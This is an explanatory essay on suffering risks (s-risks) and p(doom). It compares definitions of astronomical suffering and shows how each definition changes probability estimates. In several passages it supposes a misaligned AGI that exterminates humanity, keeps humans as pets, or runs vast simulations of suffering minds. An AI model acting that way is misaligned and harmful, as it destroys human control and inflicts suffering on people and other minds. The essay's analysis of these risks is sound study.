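# How likely are suffering risks, and should they be tracked alongside p(doom)?

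## What do "s-risk" and "p(doom)" mean?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably irreversible disaster, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. Both terms developed among overlapping groups of philosophers, AI researchers and members of the effective altruism movement, which seeks to do the most good with limited money and time. Both concern unprecedented events, so estimates of their probability have to rest on judgement rather than past frequencies.

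### Probability and expected value

Any probability given for human extinction is subjective, because there are no past cases to count the way an insurer counts car accidents. It expresses a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. Someone whose credence in an event is 10% thinks it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

A subjective probability need not be arbitrary. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the relevant probability as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence available now. In this sense, a cave is unsafe for a walker who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if the cave is empty. New evidence changes the probability, even if nothing in the cave has changed.

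Bostrom also pointed out that an estimate should account for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the probability is one in a hundred. The possible flaw then adds one in 100,000 to the estimate, ten times the original figure. Very small probabilities for poorly understood events are therefore hard to defend.

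Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can afford to repair only one of two dams, and both repairs cost the same. The upper dam has a 10% chance of failing, which would kill 100 people. The lower dam has a 1% chance of failing, which would kill 5,000. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 lives for the upper dam and 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 lives for the lower. On expected value alone, the town should repair the lower dam, even though the upper dam is ten times as likely to fail.

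### Extinction risk, existential risk and p(doom)

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of what humanity, or intelligent life descended from it, could have become. Bostrom listed three ways this loss could happen without humanity dying out early. Civilisation might stagnate permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It might reach the height of its technology in a badly flawed form. His example is a rich and busy world run by machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy it. Or civilisation might start well and later fall into ruin.

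To explain why these outcomes rank so far above ordinary disasters, Bostrom borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom roughly estimated that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. This value depends on future lives usually being good, while writers on s-risks start from the possibility that a great many will not be.

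P(doom) began as shorthand among rationalists, a loose online community whose members like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs. The earliest known use seems to be a comment on the forum LessWrong in May 2009 by the programmer Tim Tyler. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that the appeal of saving the world and the attention that alarm attracts were partly responsible. AI researchers also adopted the term, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent figures, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the dangers. By December, people in the technology industry were asking one another for their p(doom), according to Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023).

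p(doom) reached the wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly backed him. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many readers first learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Inside a laboratory, Axios observed, a p(doom) of 10% can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside compare it with a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

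People use p(doom) to mean different things. A typical definition, from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". People differ over what counts as similar, what period the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that very powerful AI gets built at all. Someone who gives such AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does, can honestly answer either 20% or 50%. Stated values run from almost zero to above 99%, and some of that spread may come from people answering different questions.

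### What an s-risk would look like

In 2017 Max Daniel, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), introduced s-risks to newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The text of his talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), gives a working definition of an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Other writers set the threshold differently.

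Factory farming is the nearest existing comparison to an s-risk. Many people think the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to create it. The industry has no wish to hurt hens, but it keeps breeding them into these lives because cheap eggs sell. Daniel described s-risks as about as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. An example would be a future economy that runs on vast numbers of digital minds, computer-based systems that may be able to have experiences, whose work involves something like constant pain and who cannot tell anyone.

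Daniel took his illustration from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, a digital copy of a human, refuses to run her owner's smart home, so a technician speeds up her time. She lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Greta's suffering alone is not an s-risk, and Daniel thought it virtually certain that events would never unfold in just this way. But the story shows why digital minds matter so much to the scale of suffering. If six months pass for her in five seconds, her mind is running about three million times faster than a human one, and a single machine could produce about three million years of such experience in one calendar year.

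Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life, or 10<sup>54</sup> years of life for minds running on computers. He used these figures to show how much good extinction would prevent, but those lives could also contain suffering. The scale of that suffering depends on whether digital minds can suffer. Philosophers disagree about this, although Daniel argued that most current theories of mind allow it in principle.

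### The corner of Bostrom's grid

The relation between s-risks and other dangers is easiest to see on a grid in Bostrom's 2013 paper. One axis is scope, the number of individuals at risk, which runs from a single person to all or almost all future generations. The other is severity, how badly the event would affect each of them, which runs from barely noticeable through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks combine crushing severity with a scope of all future generations. Probability would be a third axis.

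Bostrom noted in a footnote that both axes could be extended. Scope could become "cosmic" if a catastrophe destroyed the potential of our whole region of the universe to produce intelligent beings. Severity could become "hellish", since some theories of value recognise conditions much worse than death. He did not explore either idea, but Daniel took them up four years later and classified s-risks as both cosmic in scope and hellish in severity. Daniel defined cosmic scope slightly differently, as a threat to all sentient life in the universe and not only to its chances of arising.

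Some everyday examples help to fix the axes. In 2002 Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, had drawn a smaller grid that ran from a stolen car to the end of humanity, and Daniel added the case of a person whose torturers will never let him go, which is arguably worse than a fatal crash. Together their examples fill the extended grid roughly like this:

| Scope | Endurable | Crushing | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
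| One person | Stolen car | Fatal car crash | Lifelong torture without escape |
| One region or group | Recession in one country | Genocide | |
| The whole world | Thinning of the ozone layer | | Factory farming |
| All future generations | | Human extinction | |
| The cosmos | | | S-risks |

### A short history of the idea

The concern is older than the grid. Brian Tomasik, an American essayist, began collecting his writings online in 2006, on a website now titled *Essays on Reducing Suffering*. Much of his early work dealt with wild animals, especially small ones that hatch in enormous numbers and soon starve or get eaten. He went on to argue that people could multiply such suffering by seeding other planets with life or by running simulations detailed enough to contain minds. In 2013 he left a job at Microsoft and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute. In his book *Superintelligence*,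 Bostrom discussed a related worry that he called "mindcrime", meaning harm to sentient beings inside an AI's computations.

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, was the first widely cited statement of the subject. It defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", a phrase the Center on Long-Term Risk still quotes in its introduction to the field. When Daniel spoke in Boston in 2017, his organisation was the only one he knew of in effective altruism that explicitly focused on s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering has since become a second. It publishes the work of Tobias Baumann, who sorted s-risks into types in 2018 and wrote an introductory book, *Avoiding the Worst* (2022).

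Many of these writers hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views on which reducing suffering has special priority over other goods, such as creating happiness. The concept of an s-risk doesn't depend on those views. On nearly every moral view, suffering is bad when other things are equal, so there is some reason to prevent an s-risk. People disagree about how much that reason weighs against others.

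### Where the two risks overlap

Extinction and astronomical suffering can occur together or separately. Contributors to LessWrong illustrate the combinations with a misaligned AGI, that is, an artificial general intelligence, roughly as capable as people across the board or more so, whose goals are not the ones its makers wanted:

| | Humanity dies out | Humanity does not die out |
|---|---|---|
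| **Astronomical suffering** | The AGI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AGI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No astronomical suffering** | The AGI wipes out humans | The AGI keeps humans as pets, which limits their growth but causes no immense suffering |

All four cells are existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, since in each of them humanity loses its long-term potential. The probability of extinction is the total of the left-hand column, and the probability of an s-risk is the total of the upper row. With invented figures of 1% for each of the upper cells, 8% for plain extinction and 5% for humans as pets, extinction would have a probability of 9%, an s-risk 2%, and an existential catastrophe of any kind 15%. Knowing the extinction figure alone would not tell anyone the s-risk figure. (The table also leaves out futures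 that go well for humanity while a large minority of other minds suffer, which some people would count as s-risks and others as a price worth paying.)

Daniel cautioned that although s-risks are the worst risks in scope and severity, preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do. That also depends on how likely they are, how much anyone can do about them, and how many people are already trying. He thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk later judged the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Neither gave a percentage. Prominent AI researchers are now asked for their p(doom) in interviews, and their answers make headlines, but hardly anyone has put a figure on the likelihood of s-risks.

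## What would have to happen for an s-risk to have occurred?

A risk is the chance of a bad event, so strictly speaking only the event can occur. MichaelA (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, proposed calling the event a "suffering catastrophe", although writers sometimes use "s-risk" for both the risk and the event. Anyone estimating the probability of such a catastrophe must first decide which futures would count as one. At least four definitions are in use. Some of the most horrible futures count under all of them, but many others count under only some, including futures that most people would be glad to see.

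### Four definitions

For an s-risk to have occurred under Max Daniel's 2017 definition, the suffering must vastly exceed "all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". We call this the historical threshold.

The current text of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) instead uses a relative threshold. An event qualifies if it would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and the Center judges what is significant by comparison with the total suffering that the future can be expected to contain. The Center takes this expected value over all possible futures but counts only "action-relevant" suffering, the part that people can influence, because the rest might turn out to be far larger.

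Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, uses a different benchmark. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page of his last updated in December 2017, describes a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death". The outcome of building an AGI qualifies only if it is worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe then being filled with paperclips. Paperclips are the field's stock example of a worthless product that an AI with the wrong goal might make out of everything in reach. The benchmark is therefore a universe that contains no minds. Yudkowsky needed the term for an engineering rule that an AGI's design should stay far from any design that could produce such an outcome. Bostrom had already used the term "hyperexistential catastrophe" in a 2014 talk. Some later descriptions add that the fate has to be astronomical in scale.

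The newest term is "hellish existential catastrophe". The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Hellish existential catastrophe*, last edited in March 2023, defines it as an event that both destroys humanity's long-term potential and creates "negative value on an astronomical scale". Negative value can include things other than suffering, such as injustice, for anyone who thinks these are bad in themselves. The entry gives "hyperexistential catastrophe" as a synonym, but an event could meet one term's definition without meeting the other's.

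### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk changed its wording

The Center itself used to define s-risks by the historical threshold. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) originally quoted that definition from the essay by Althaus and Gloor. The FAQ now quotes the same essay with the relative threshold, so "cosmically significant amounts" appears to be a later revision, not the essay's 2016 wording. Baumann still uses the historical threshold further down the page, where he compares s-risks with existential risks, and he does not explain the change.

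Part of the explanation lies in a late-2018 discussion of *Launching the EAF Fund*, which announced the Effective Altruism Foundation's fund for research on s-risks from AI. The fund's mission statement equated s-risks with "worst-case risks". One reader objected that the Center's literature classed a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals and 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones as an s-risk. Only one individual in ten billion is unhappy in that future, and the reader thought it "a pretty amazing outcome". Another reader said that 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy individuals sounded like an s-risk even in a universe that was good on balance. One of the fund's managers replied that a new definition was already under discussion and might cover only "the few % of scenarios where most of the future's expected suffering comes from".

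In December 2019 the Center repeated the historical threshold but noted that the definition might soon change, as MichaelA recorded. By September 2022 Lukas Gloor was calling that definition outdated in a comment under MichaelA's post, where he gave two reasons for replacing it. First, if a galaxy-wide utopia where people occasionally get headaches is an "s-risk", the label seems to imply that somebody ought to prevent the whole utopia. Nobody at the Center had intended this, but readers kept finding it off-putting. Second, if the term covers events too minor to be a priority even for people who care most about suffering, s-risks in general start to look unimportant.

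The revision is not quite complete, because the current essay still presents the 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings as an s-risk. Under the relative threshold, they count as one only for someone who expects fairly little suffering. A person who sees a 1% chance of a future with 10<sup>34</sup> sufferers already expects 10<sup>32</sup> of them, ten million times the number in the example.

### Five futures

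The table applies all four definitions to the same cases to make their differences easier to see. In it, "potential" means humanity's long-term potential, and the verdicts are based on the assumption that animals and digital minds can suffer.

| Future | Historical threshold | Relative threshold | Hyperexistential | Hellish existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flourishing galaxy in which a tiny share suffer intensely | Yes, if the galaxy's population is large enough | Only for someone who expects little worse | No, unless happiness cannot outweigh such suffering | No, with the same exception |
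| A universe of mildly unhappy minds | Yes, unless the suffering has to be severe | Probably, if mild suffering adds up | Yes, if mild suffering adds up | Yes, if mild suffering adds up |
| Wild animals spread to other planets | Yes against human history; slower against animal history | Only for someone who expects little worse | Depends on how much good comes with it | Depends on whether potential is lost |
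| A thousand people in endless torture, and nobody else | Not for a very long time | No, for almost anyone | Yes, unless the scale has to be astronomical | Doubtful, because they are so few |
| Extinction, then an AI that runs vast numbers of suffering simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four definitions agree only on the last row. Two parts of Yudkowsky's description give different answers for the universe of mildly unhappy minds. A slightly unhappy life is hardly a fate worse than death, and most people who had one would want to keep it. But if welfare adds up across individuals, 10<sup>30</sup> slightly unhappy lives have an enormous negative total, which is worse than his benchmark, a universe of paperclips, where the total is zero.

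Whether wild animal suffering passes the historical threshold depends on how many planets have animals and for how long. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years. If future settlers gave a thousand planets a biosphere like Earth's, matching the suffering of all Earth's past animals would take about 500,000 years. With a million planets, it would take about 500 years. Vastly exceeding that suffering would take longer. Whether this future is also an existential catastrophe depends on how good a future must be to fulfill humanity's potential. MichaelA sets that standard near the best future humanity could reach, and thinks a future locked into vast non-human suffering probably falls well short. Someone who cares mainly about human flourishing could disagree.

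The thousand people under torture are a hard case because their suffering is extreme and lasts forever, but there are few of them. Roughly 10<sup>11</sup> humans have ever lived. If they averaged 30 years each, humanity has lived through about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> years of life, good and bad together. A thousand people would accumulate 10<sup>12</sup> years of torture in a billion years, a third of that total. After a trillion years, they would have accumulated about 300 times the human total. If the victims are digital, the speed at which their minds run matters as much as duration. A thousand minds running as fast as Greta's in the *Black Mirror* episode would live through three billion years of torture in each calendar year, and would reach the human total in about a thousand years.

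The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* excludes dystopias of limited size. An inescapable, oppressive world government would qualify only if the suffering reached an astronomical scale, for instance by spreading to other planets. The philosopher Simon Knutsson also puts numbers ahead of duration. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), he argued that with a fixed number of individuals, the instances of severe misery stay relatively limited however long the lives last. He considers the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals a basic risk factor. Yudkowsky's benchmark for a hyperexistential catastrophe, a future worse than a universe of paperclips, does not require large numbers. A future in which a thousand people are tortured endlessly and everyone else is dead would meet it without clearly being an s-risk.

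### A galaxy of 10<sup>20</sup> minds

Whether the flourishing galaxy counts as an s-risk might affect the overall probability more than how any other future is classified. Suppose it holds 10<sup>20</sup> minds with lives about as long as human ones, and one in a million suffers intensely throughout life. That makes 10<sup>14</sup> sufferers, a thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. Even if all those humans had suffered intensely from birth to death, the galaxy would contain a thousand times as much suffering, which makes it an s-risk by the historical threshold.

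That verdict depends on gross counting, which adds up the suffering and ignores everything else. Net counting weighs the good lives against the bad ones. For every sufferer, the galaxy has 999,999 others who are doing well, so under net counting its value is hugely positive and it is not an s-risk, unless one life of intense suffering outweighs about a million happy ones. The number of happy lives a person thinks it takes to outweigh one such life is that person's exchange rate.

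The historical threshold mentions only suffering, which suggests gross counting. Knutsson reports that writers on s-risks generally include mixed futures as long as they contain vast severe suffering, and he agrees with them. He also concedes that the words "risk" and "disaster" carry a value judgement, so whether a mixed future deserves either name is a moral question that counting can't settle. Some people in the field reserve "s-risk" for suffering great enough to make the whole future's value negative. They could put the galaxy's s-risk probability at 0% while Knutsson put it at 100%, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

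The answer changes again if past suffering includes that of animals. "All suffering that has existed on Earth" seems to include them, and insects make up most of the count. By a common estimate, about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any moment. If that figure has held for 400 million years, with one generation a year, about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> insects have lived. Nobody knows whether insects suffer, and their lives are short. But if an average insect's suffering amounts to one millionth of an intensely unhappy human-length life, past insect suffering equals 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> such lives, or 40 million times the suffering in the galaxy. The galaxy's suffering would then fall far short of the historical threshold, even under gross counting.

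The same 10<sup>14</sup> sufferers could therefore exceed the baseline by a factor of a thousand or fall short of it by a factor of 40 million, depending on whose suffering the baseline includes. This choice matters less in the very largest futures. If one in a million of Bostrom's 10<sup>54</sup> years of digital life contained intense suffering, the total would be 10<sup>48</sup> years, far more than any plausible estimate for Earth's past. The choice matters most in futures of middling size, where civilisation has spread beyond Earth but has not filled space with computers.

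### A threshold that moves with the forecaster

The relative threshold avoids the baseline problem because it doesn't depend on Earth's past. But it is circular, because it depends on the forecaster's own expectation of future suffering, which already takes into account the events whose probability the forecaster is trying to estimate.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement showed a problem with one reading of the definition, under which an event counts as an s-risk if its occurrence would raise expected suffering well above the present level. Suppose an event has probability *p* and would cause an amount of suffering *S*. Let *R* be the expected suffering from everything else, which for simplicity does not depend on the event. Expected future suffering is then *pS* + *R*. Learning that the event will definitely happen would raise this to *S* + *R*, an increase of (1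 − *p*)*S*. If the event is already almost certain, the increase is close to zero, because the earlier expectation included nearly all of *S*. A virtually inevitable catastrophe would therefore not be an s-risk, which is absurd.

The reader suggested fixing this by comparing the future in which the event happens with the one in which it doesn't. The difference is *S*, however likely the event is, and the event counts if *S* is significant relative to *pS* + *R*. An inevitable catastrophe can now count. The reader also noticed another oddity that this fix leaves in place, which can arise with only two events.

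Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a cruel interstellar economy that would create 10<sup>20</sup> sufferers, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a war between superintelligent AIs that would create 10<sup>30</sup>. The economy contributes 10<sup>19</sup> expected sufferers and the war 10<sup>18</sup>, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The economy would create about nine times the expected total and the war far more, so both count as s-risks. The forecaster's probability of some s-risk is therefore just over 10%.

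Suppose the forecaster then reads something alarming and raises the chance of the war to one in a million. The war's contribution to the expected total rises to 10<sup>24</sup>. The economy's 10<sup>20</sup> sufferers are only one part in ten thousand of that total, so the economy no longer counts as an s-risk, although nothing about it has changed. Only the war still counts, so the forecaster's probability of an s-risk falls from 10% to one in a million, even though the forecaster now expects far more suffering.

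Two people can also agree on exactly what would happen in some future and disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because they hold different views about other futures. Restricting the definition to action-relevant suffering makes the threshold also depend on what people think they can influence. Such a definition gives a forecaster little to check afterwards, when the expectations of 2026 may seem outdated.

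Gloor accepted this dependence because he wanted the definition to help set priorities. He argued that, under the relative threshold, s-risks are unlikely to be negligible on most moral views that give weight to the long-term future. He allowed an exception for views on which one utopia offsets one dystopia. He admitted that s-risks could still be negligible in practice if very bad futures are improbable or nobody finds a way to prevent them, although he believed neither. The definition works well for choosing a research project because it focuses on the events that dominate expected suffering and excludes minor suffering such as headaches.

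It works much less well as something to assign a probability to. The fund manager proposed counting only the few per cent of scenarios that contain most of the expected suffering, which would fix the answer in advance at a few per cent. A hopeful person and a gloomy one could report the same number, because it would describe how unevenly suffering is distributed across possible futures.

### Intensity, consent and the beings that count

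Gloor's headaches would easily pass the historical threshold. If each of 10<sup>20</sup> minds has a headache for one hour a year, together they spend about 10<sup>16</sup> years in pain annually, several thousand times the combined lifetimes of all humans so far. To exclude such cases, Baumann's 2022 book, quoted by Knutsson, requires *severe* suffering. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, the LessWrong wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, specifies *intense* suffering. Either word excludes the utopia with headaches and the universe of mild unhappiness. Neither comes with a measure of how bad suffering has to be, so the dispute shifts from whether pain adds up to what counts as severe or intense.

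None of the four definitions mentions consent. Baumann comes closest when he writes that virtually everyone would avoid "(involuntary) suffering" if other things were equal, but this leaves open whether freely chosen hardship counts. Knutsson treats consent as relevant to how wrong it is to impose a risk. He argues that an old hermit with no family who swims alone in the wilderness, at some risk of drowning, does nothing very objectionable, but that it is especially objectionable to expose people to extreme suffering without their agreement so that others can benefit. Adding a consent clause would probably exclude few s-risks, because the sufferers in most of the scenarios under discussion are animals, or minds that somebody creates for a purpose and cannot ask for permission beforehand.

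A much larger question is which beings can suffer. Baumann notes that s-risks do not depend on digital minds, since people could spread wild animals to other planets without any AI. But the number of possible victims grows by many orders of magnitude if computers can host minds that suffer. Someone who is sure they can will see the AI that runs simulations after human extinction as one of the worst events possible, while someone who is sure they cannot will see no suffering in it. Someone who is unsure has to multiply the probability of the scenario by the probability that the simulated minds have experiences.

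Under the historical threshold, the choice of which beings to count affects both the possible future suffering and the past suffering it is compared with. Counting insects increases the amount of suffering that future ecosystems might contain, but it also raises the baseline enormously, because so many insects have already lived. Counting digital minds adds to the future total and almost nothing to the past one. The bar is therefore lowest if we count humans and digital minds but leave out insects. Extending concern to more kinds of animal can make an s-risk less probable, which is surely an unintended result of the definition.

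An s-risk could also pass unnoticed. MichaelA describes "desired dystopias", futures that people like because they share a deeply flawed ideology or fail to recognise some form of harm. Such a future might contain huge numbers of suffering animals or digital minds without a spike in human deaths or economic damage. It would not count as a global catastrophe on the standard description, which involves serious harm to human well-being.

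### Is every s-risk an existential risk?

Baumann describes two views on whether an s-risk is also an existential risk. On the first, a civilisation could fulfil its potential while causing astronomical suffering. He imagines a thriving civilisation that depends on "suffering subroutines", parts of computer programs that feel something like pain while they do useful work. Its future contains an s-risk but no existential catastrophe. On the second view, "potential" depends on one's values. Anyone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it is free of severe suffering will see every s-risk as a loss of potential, and therefore as an existential risk by definition.

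The LessWrong entry by ignoranceprior and colleagues presents s-risks as an example of existential risk. But the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings among 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, which it calls an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been better still if the unhappy beings had been happy too. In another passage, which MichaelA quotes, it asks readers to picture a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. A person would have to believe that the happiness outweighs the suffering to regard that universe as humanity's full potential. MichaelA thinks it is a mistake to treat the two kinds of risk as entirely distinct or to treat one as a subset of the other.

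Another difference is that existential catastrophes are permanent, while an s-risk can meet the historical threshold without being permanent. A civilisation might run cruel simulations for ten thousand years, come to regret them, and then flourish for a billion years. The suffering could exceed everything in Earth's past without any lasting loss of potential. Whether this would also be an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) examines whether to judge an event by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time, and whether a loss of prospects means lost potential or lost expected value. When the civilisation starts its simulations, the expected value of its future may collapse while the best outcomes are still within reach. Starting them would then be an existential catastrophe in terms of expected value but not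 in terms of potential.

The term "hellish existential catastrophe" covers only the worst existential risks. It excludes any s-risk that does not destroy humanity's potential, so people who disagree about what that potential is will also disagree about which s-risks the term covers.

### How the definitions move the probability

The same beliefs can produce very different probabilities of an s-risk, depending on how the term is defined. In an invented example, a person gives the flourishing galaxy of 10<sup>20</sup> minds a probability of 40%, the universe of mildly unhappy minds 4%, the spread of wild animals 5%, the thousand people in endless torture 1%, extinction followed by suffering simulations 2%, and futures without large-scale suffering the remaining 48%. The person thinks that happiness outweighs suffering in the galaxy, that humans prosper enough to make the spread of wild animals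 good on balance, and that the simulations would contain far more suffering than all the other futures combined.

| Definition | Futures that count | Probability of an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Historical threshold, any suffering, past humans as baseline | Galaxy, mild unhappiness, wild animals, simulations | 51% |
| Historical threshold, severe suffering only, past animals in the baseline | Simulations, and wild animals if they spread widely enough | 2% or 7% |
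| Relative threshold | Simulations | 2% |
| Hyperexistential risk | Torture, simulations, and mild unhappiness if it adds up | 3% or 7% |
| Hellish existential catastrophe | Simulations, and mild unhappiness if it adds up | 2% or 6% |

The loosest version of the historical threshold pushes the probability of an s-risk towards one for anyone who expects civilisation to grow enormously. Among 10<sup>20</sup> minds, many would almost certainly suffer, so an s-risk is about as likely as a very large future. The probability is lower if the threshold requires severe suffering or if the baseline includes animals.

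"Hellish existential catastrophe" pushes the probability towards zero because it requires two demanding conditions to hold together. For most people, hyperexistential risk is nearly as narrow. But both definitions depend partly on a person's values. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh intense suffering would judge the flourishing galaxy and the planets full of wild animals worse than a universe of paperclips. With the same beliefs about what will happen, that person's probability of a hyperexistential outcome would be 52%. The relative threshold can raise or lower the probability, but it tends to give low figures for people who take the most extreme futures seriously, because those futures raise the threshold that other outcomes must meet.

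These differences may explain some apparent disagreements about s-risks. Daniel's comparison with extinction covered everything above the historical threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares only the *worst* s-risks with extinction. Daniel's higher estimate and the Center's lower one could therefore both be correct.

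## How could suffering on that scale come about?

Nobody alive today could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so estimating its probability has to begin with how that might change. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible routes by cause. Incidental s-risks arise when people or AI systems pursue some other aim, and the most efficient way to reach it involves suffering that they don't care about enough to avoid. Agential s-risks come from agents who intend harm, and natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent. Baumann presents his examples as informed guesses, since future risks may be as hard to foresee as the atomic bomb was for a medieval scholar. He allows that all his scenarios together may account for only a small fraction of the danger.

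Almost every route depends on a huge increase in the number of beings who can suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees space settlement, by humans or by a misaligned AI, as a major way this could happen. Digital minds could also multiply the number on Earth. Without either development, most of the scenarios below would be similar in scale to past atrocities.

### Digital minds at work

An economy that runs on digital minds could create an s-risk without anyone wishing the minds harm. For this to happen, somebody must have the computing power to run minds in enormous numbers, and the minds must be able to suffer. Their work, or the training for it, must make them suffer. Preventing that suffering must also require a sacrifice that whoever is in charge is unwilling to make.

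Slavery is a precedent for that unwillingness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that slaveholders, apart from the punishments they inflicted, generally did not aim to cause suffering but tolerated it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration. An article from 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice charity, argues that past societies failed to see their own atrocities, so it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago.

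Digital minds might find it even harder than earlier victims to make others notice their suffering. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that people may fail to recognise sentient AI systems, and that developers could design some of them to suppress their real desires. Enslaved people's testimony about their treatment helped to end slavery, but training could remove such testimony from a digital mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which trillions of artificial minds labour in terrible conditions. In one year, three trillion minds running at human speed would accumulate as many years of experience as all humans have so far.

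The weakest step in the argument seems to be the condition that useful minds must suffer. The Center's guide concludes that an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that work well without suffering. Baumann suggests that this may be hard, because animals evolved to learn from pain. Negative reward signals might therefore make learning more efficient, and sufficiently complex learners might be capable of suffering.

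Simple arithmetic weakens that argument. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to make the total as large as possible. Suppose a task lasts exactly *T* steps and every reward lies between −10 and 0. If the programmer adds 10 to each reward, the range becomes 0 to 10, and every possible course of action gains the same 10*T*, so the best one is still the best. A negative reward is therefore no evidence of pain. If such a program can suffer, that must depend on how it processes the reward, and nobody knows which kinds of processing cause suffering.

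### Minds inside simulations

An AI might create minds that suffer as a side effect of its own thinking, a worry Bostrom called "mindcrime". To predict what people will do, it might model them in such detail that the models are conscious. Baumann suggests that an advanced AI could run many simulations like this to learn about human psychology or to work out how a rival would behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a civilisation that simulates the evolution of life on many worlds to learn what aliens might be like. The simulations include generations of animals that go hungry and fall ill. Rescuing them would make the simulations less accurate, so the civilisation has a reason not to intervene.

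Animal testing and past experiments on people without their consent are the closest precedents. Baumann adds entertainment as another possible cause. Crowds once watched gladiators fight, and violent games have no victims today only because the characters feel nothing.

Simulations could cause an s-risk only if detailed ones are worth the computing resources they use and the detail is of a kind that produces experience. Either condition could easily fail. A weather forecaster doesn't track every molecule of air, and an AI may be able to predict a person from past behaviour without recreating that person's inner life. But if detailed simulations are worth running, this route to an s-risk requires neither human cruelty nor human survival, since an AI that cared only about paperclips might still run them to plan ahead. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks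 of Astronomical Suffering*, also see superintelligent AI as a possible remedy. An AI that gave some weight to the welfare of simulated beings could choose less detailed models.

### Farms and wildlife beyond Earth

Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020, according to figures the Center on Long-Term Risk cites. Baumann does not count even this as an s-risk, but copying today's farms on a thousand planets would multiply the suffering by a thousand. For that to happen, settlers would have to keep eating animals, farm them on a vast number of worlds, and keep neglecting their welfare. Continued demand for farmed meat is the most doubtful of these conditions. Cultivated meat may replace it, and settlers who have to grow all their crops in greenhouses would waste most of what they fed to animals.

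Wild animals could spread with less effort, since nobody has to look after them. Settlers might terraform planets, which means making them habitable for life from Earth. They might also send microbes to barren worlds and leave them to evolve, a plan known as directed panspermia. For either to cause suffering on a large scale, animals would have to establish themselves, be capable of suffering, and get no help with disease, hunger or predators. Wild animals on Earth have almost always gone without such help. Many people value undisturbed nature for its own sake, and the Center thinks settlers who share that view might accept the extra suffering.

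The main doubt about this route is that few aims require it. A civilisation that wants more minds or more production could probably get both with fewer resources from computers than from ecosystems. Panspermia also requires a very long wait, since animals appeared on Earth roughly three billion years after the first life.

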